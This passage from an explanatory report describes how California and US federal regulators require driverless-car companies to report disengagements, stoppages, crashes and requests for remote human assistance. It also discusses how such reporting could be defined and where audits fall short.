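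The audits described in the replies mostly concern remote sessions. They can reveal bad answers, but not cases in which a vehicle should have asked for help but didn't. The companies may look for those cases elsewhere, since Markey's questions were about remote staff. Waymo also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance in 2025, including a multi-day visit. That audit covered training and procedures and did not measure how often the scheme fails.

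### What companies have to report

Some information is compulsory. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which driverless vehicles may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates those that carry passengers.

California's DMV used to require companies testing autonomous vehicles to report every disengagement, meaning any time the autonomous mode was switched off, even as a precaution. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that it dropped these reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new reports cover cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. Cautious drivers are no longer penalised, but companies now have to judge which takeovers count.

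California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adopted rules on 28 April. The rules require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, although some provisions take effect later. Immobilisations per mile would be a useful measure of outcomes. The announcement doesn't list requests for remote help among the new metrics, so a car could request help 20 times on every trip and still appear faultless if it never got stuck.

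Emergency services can check some of the other duties themselves. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The DMV may also limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it.

Before a November 2024 decision, the CPUC did not require passenger services to report in detail on stoppages, in which a vehicle stands still when it should be moving. According to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*, they must now report stoppages and citations trip by trip, and any collision within one day. Baker's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) also considers whether companies should give a 30-day attestation when they change their operating conditions. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commission approves it.

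Federal reporting centres on crashes. A 2021 order by the road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). A draft House bill would replace the order with a national database and stop states from requiring crash reports that the database already covers. Truck News' *Bill would task NHTSA with creating safety standards for AVs* describes another House bill, which would require companies to report safety data to NHTSA and set up a 24-hour hotline for public officials. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a further bill with reporting requirements for remote assistance.

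Any rule requiring companies to report their cars' requests for human help would need to define carefully what counts as a request. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, described a remote assistant as someone who can advise a vehicle in a situation "it cannot manage". Waymo's cars also send requests in situations where they could confidently proceed without help. If one company counted those requests and another didn't, the first company's cars would appear to need more help even if both companies' cars drove equally well.
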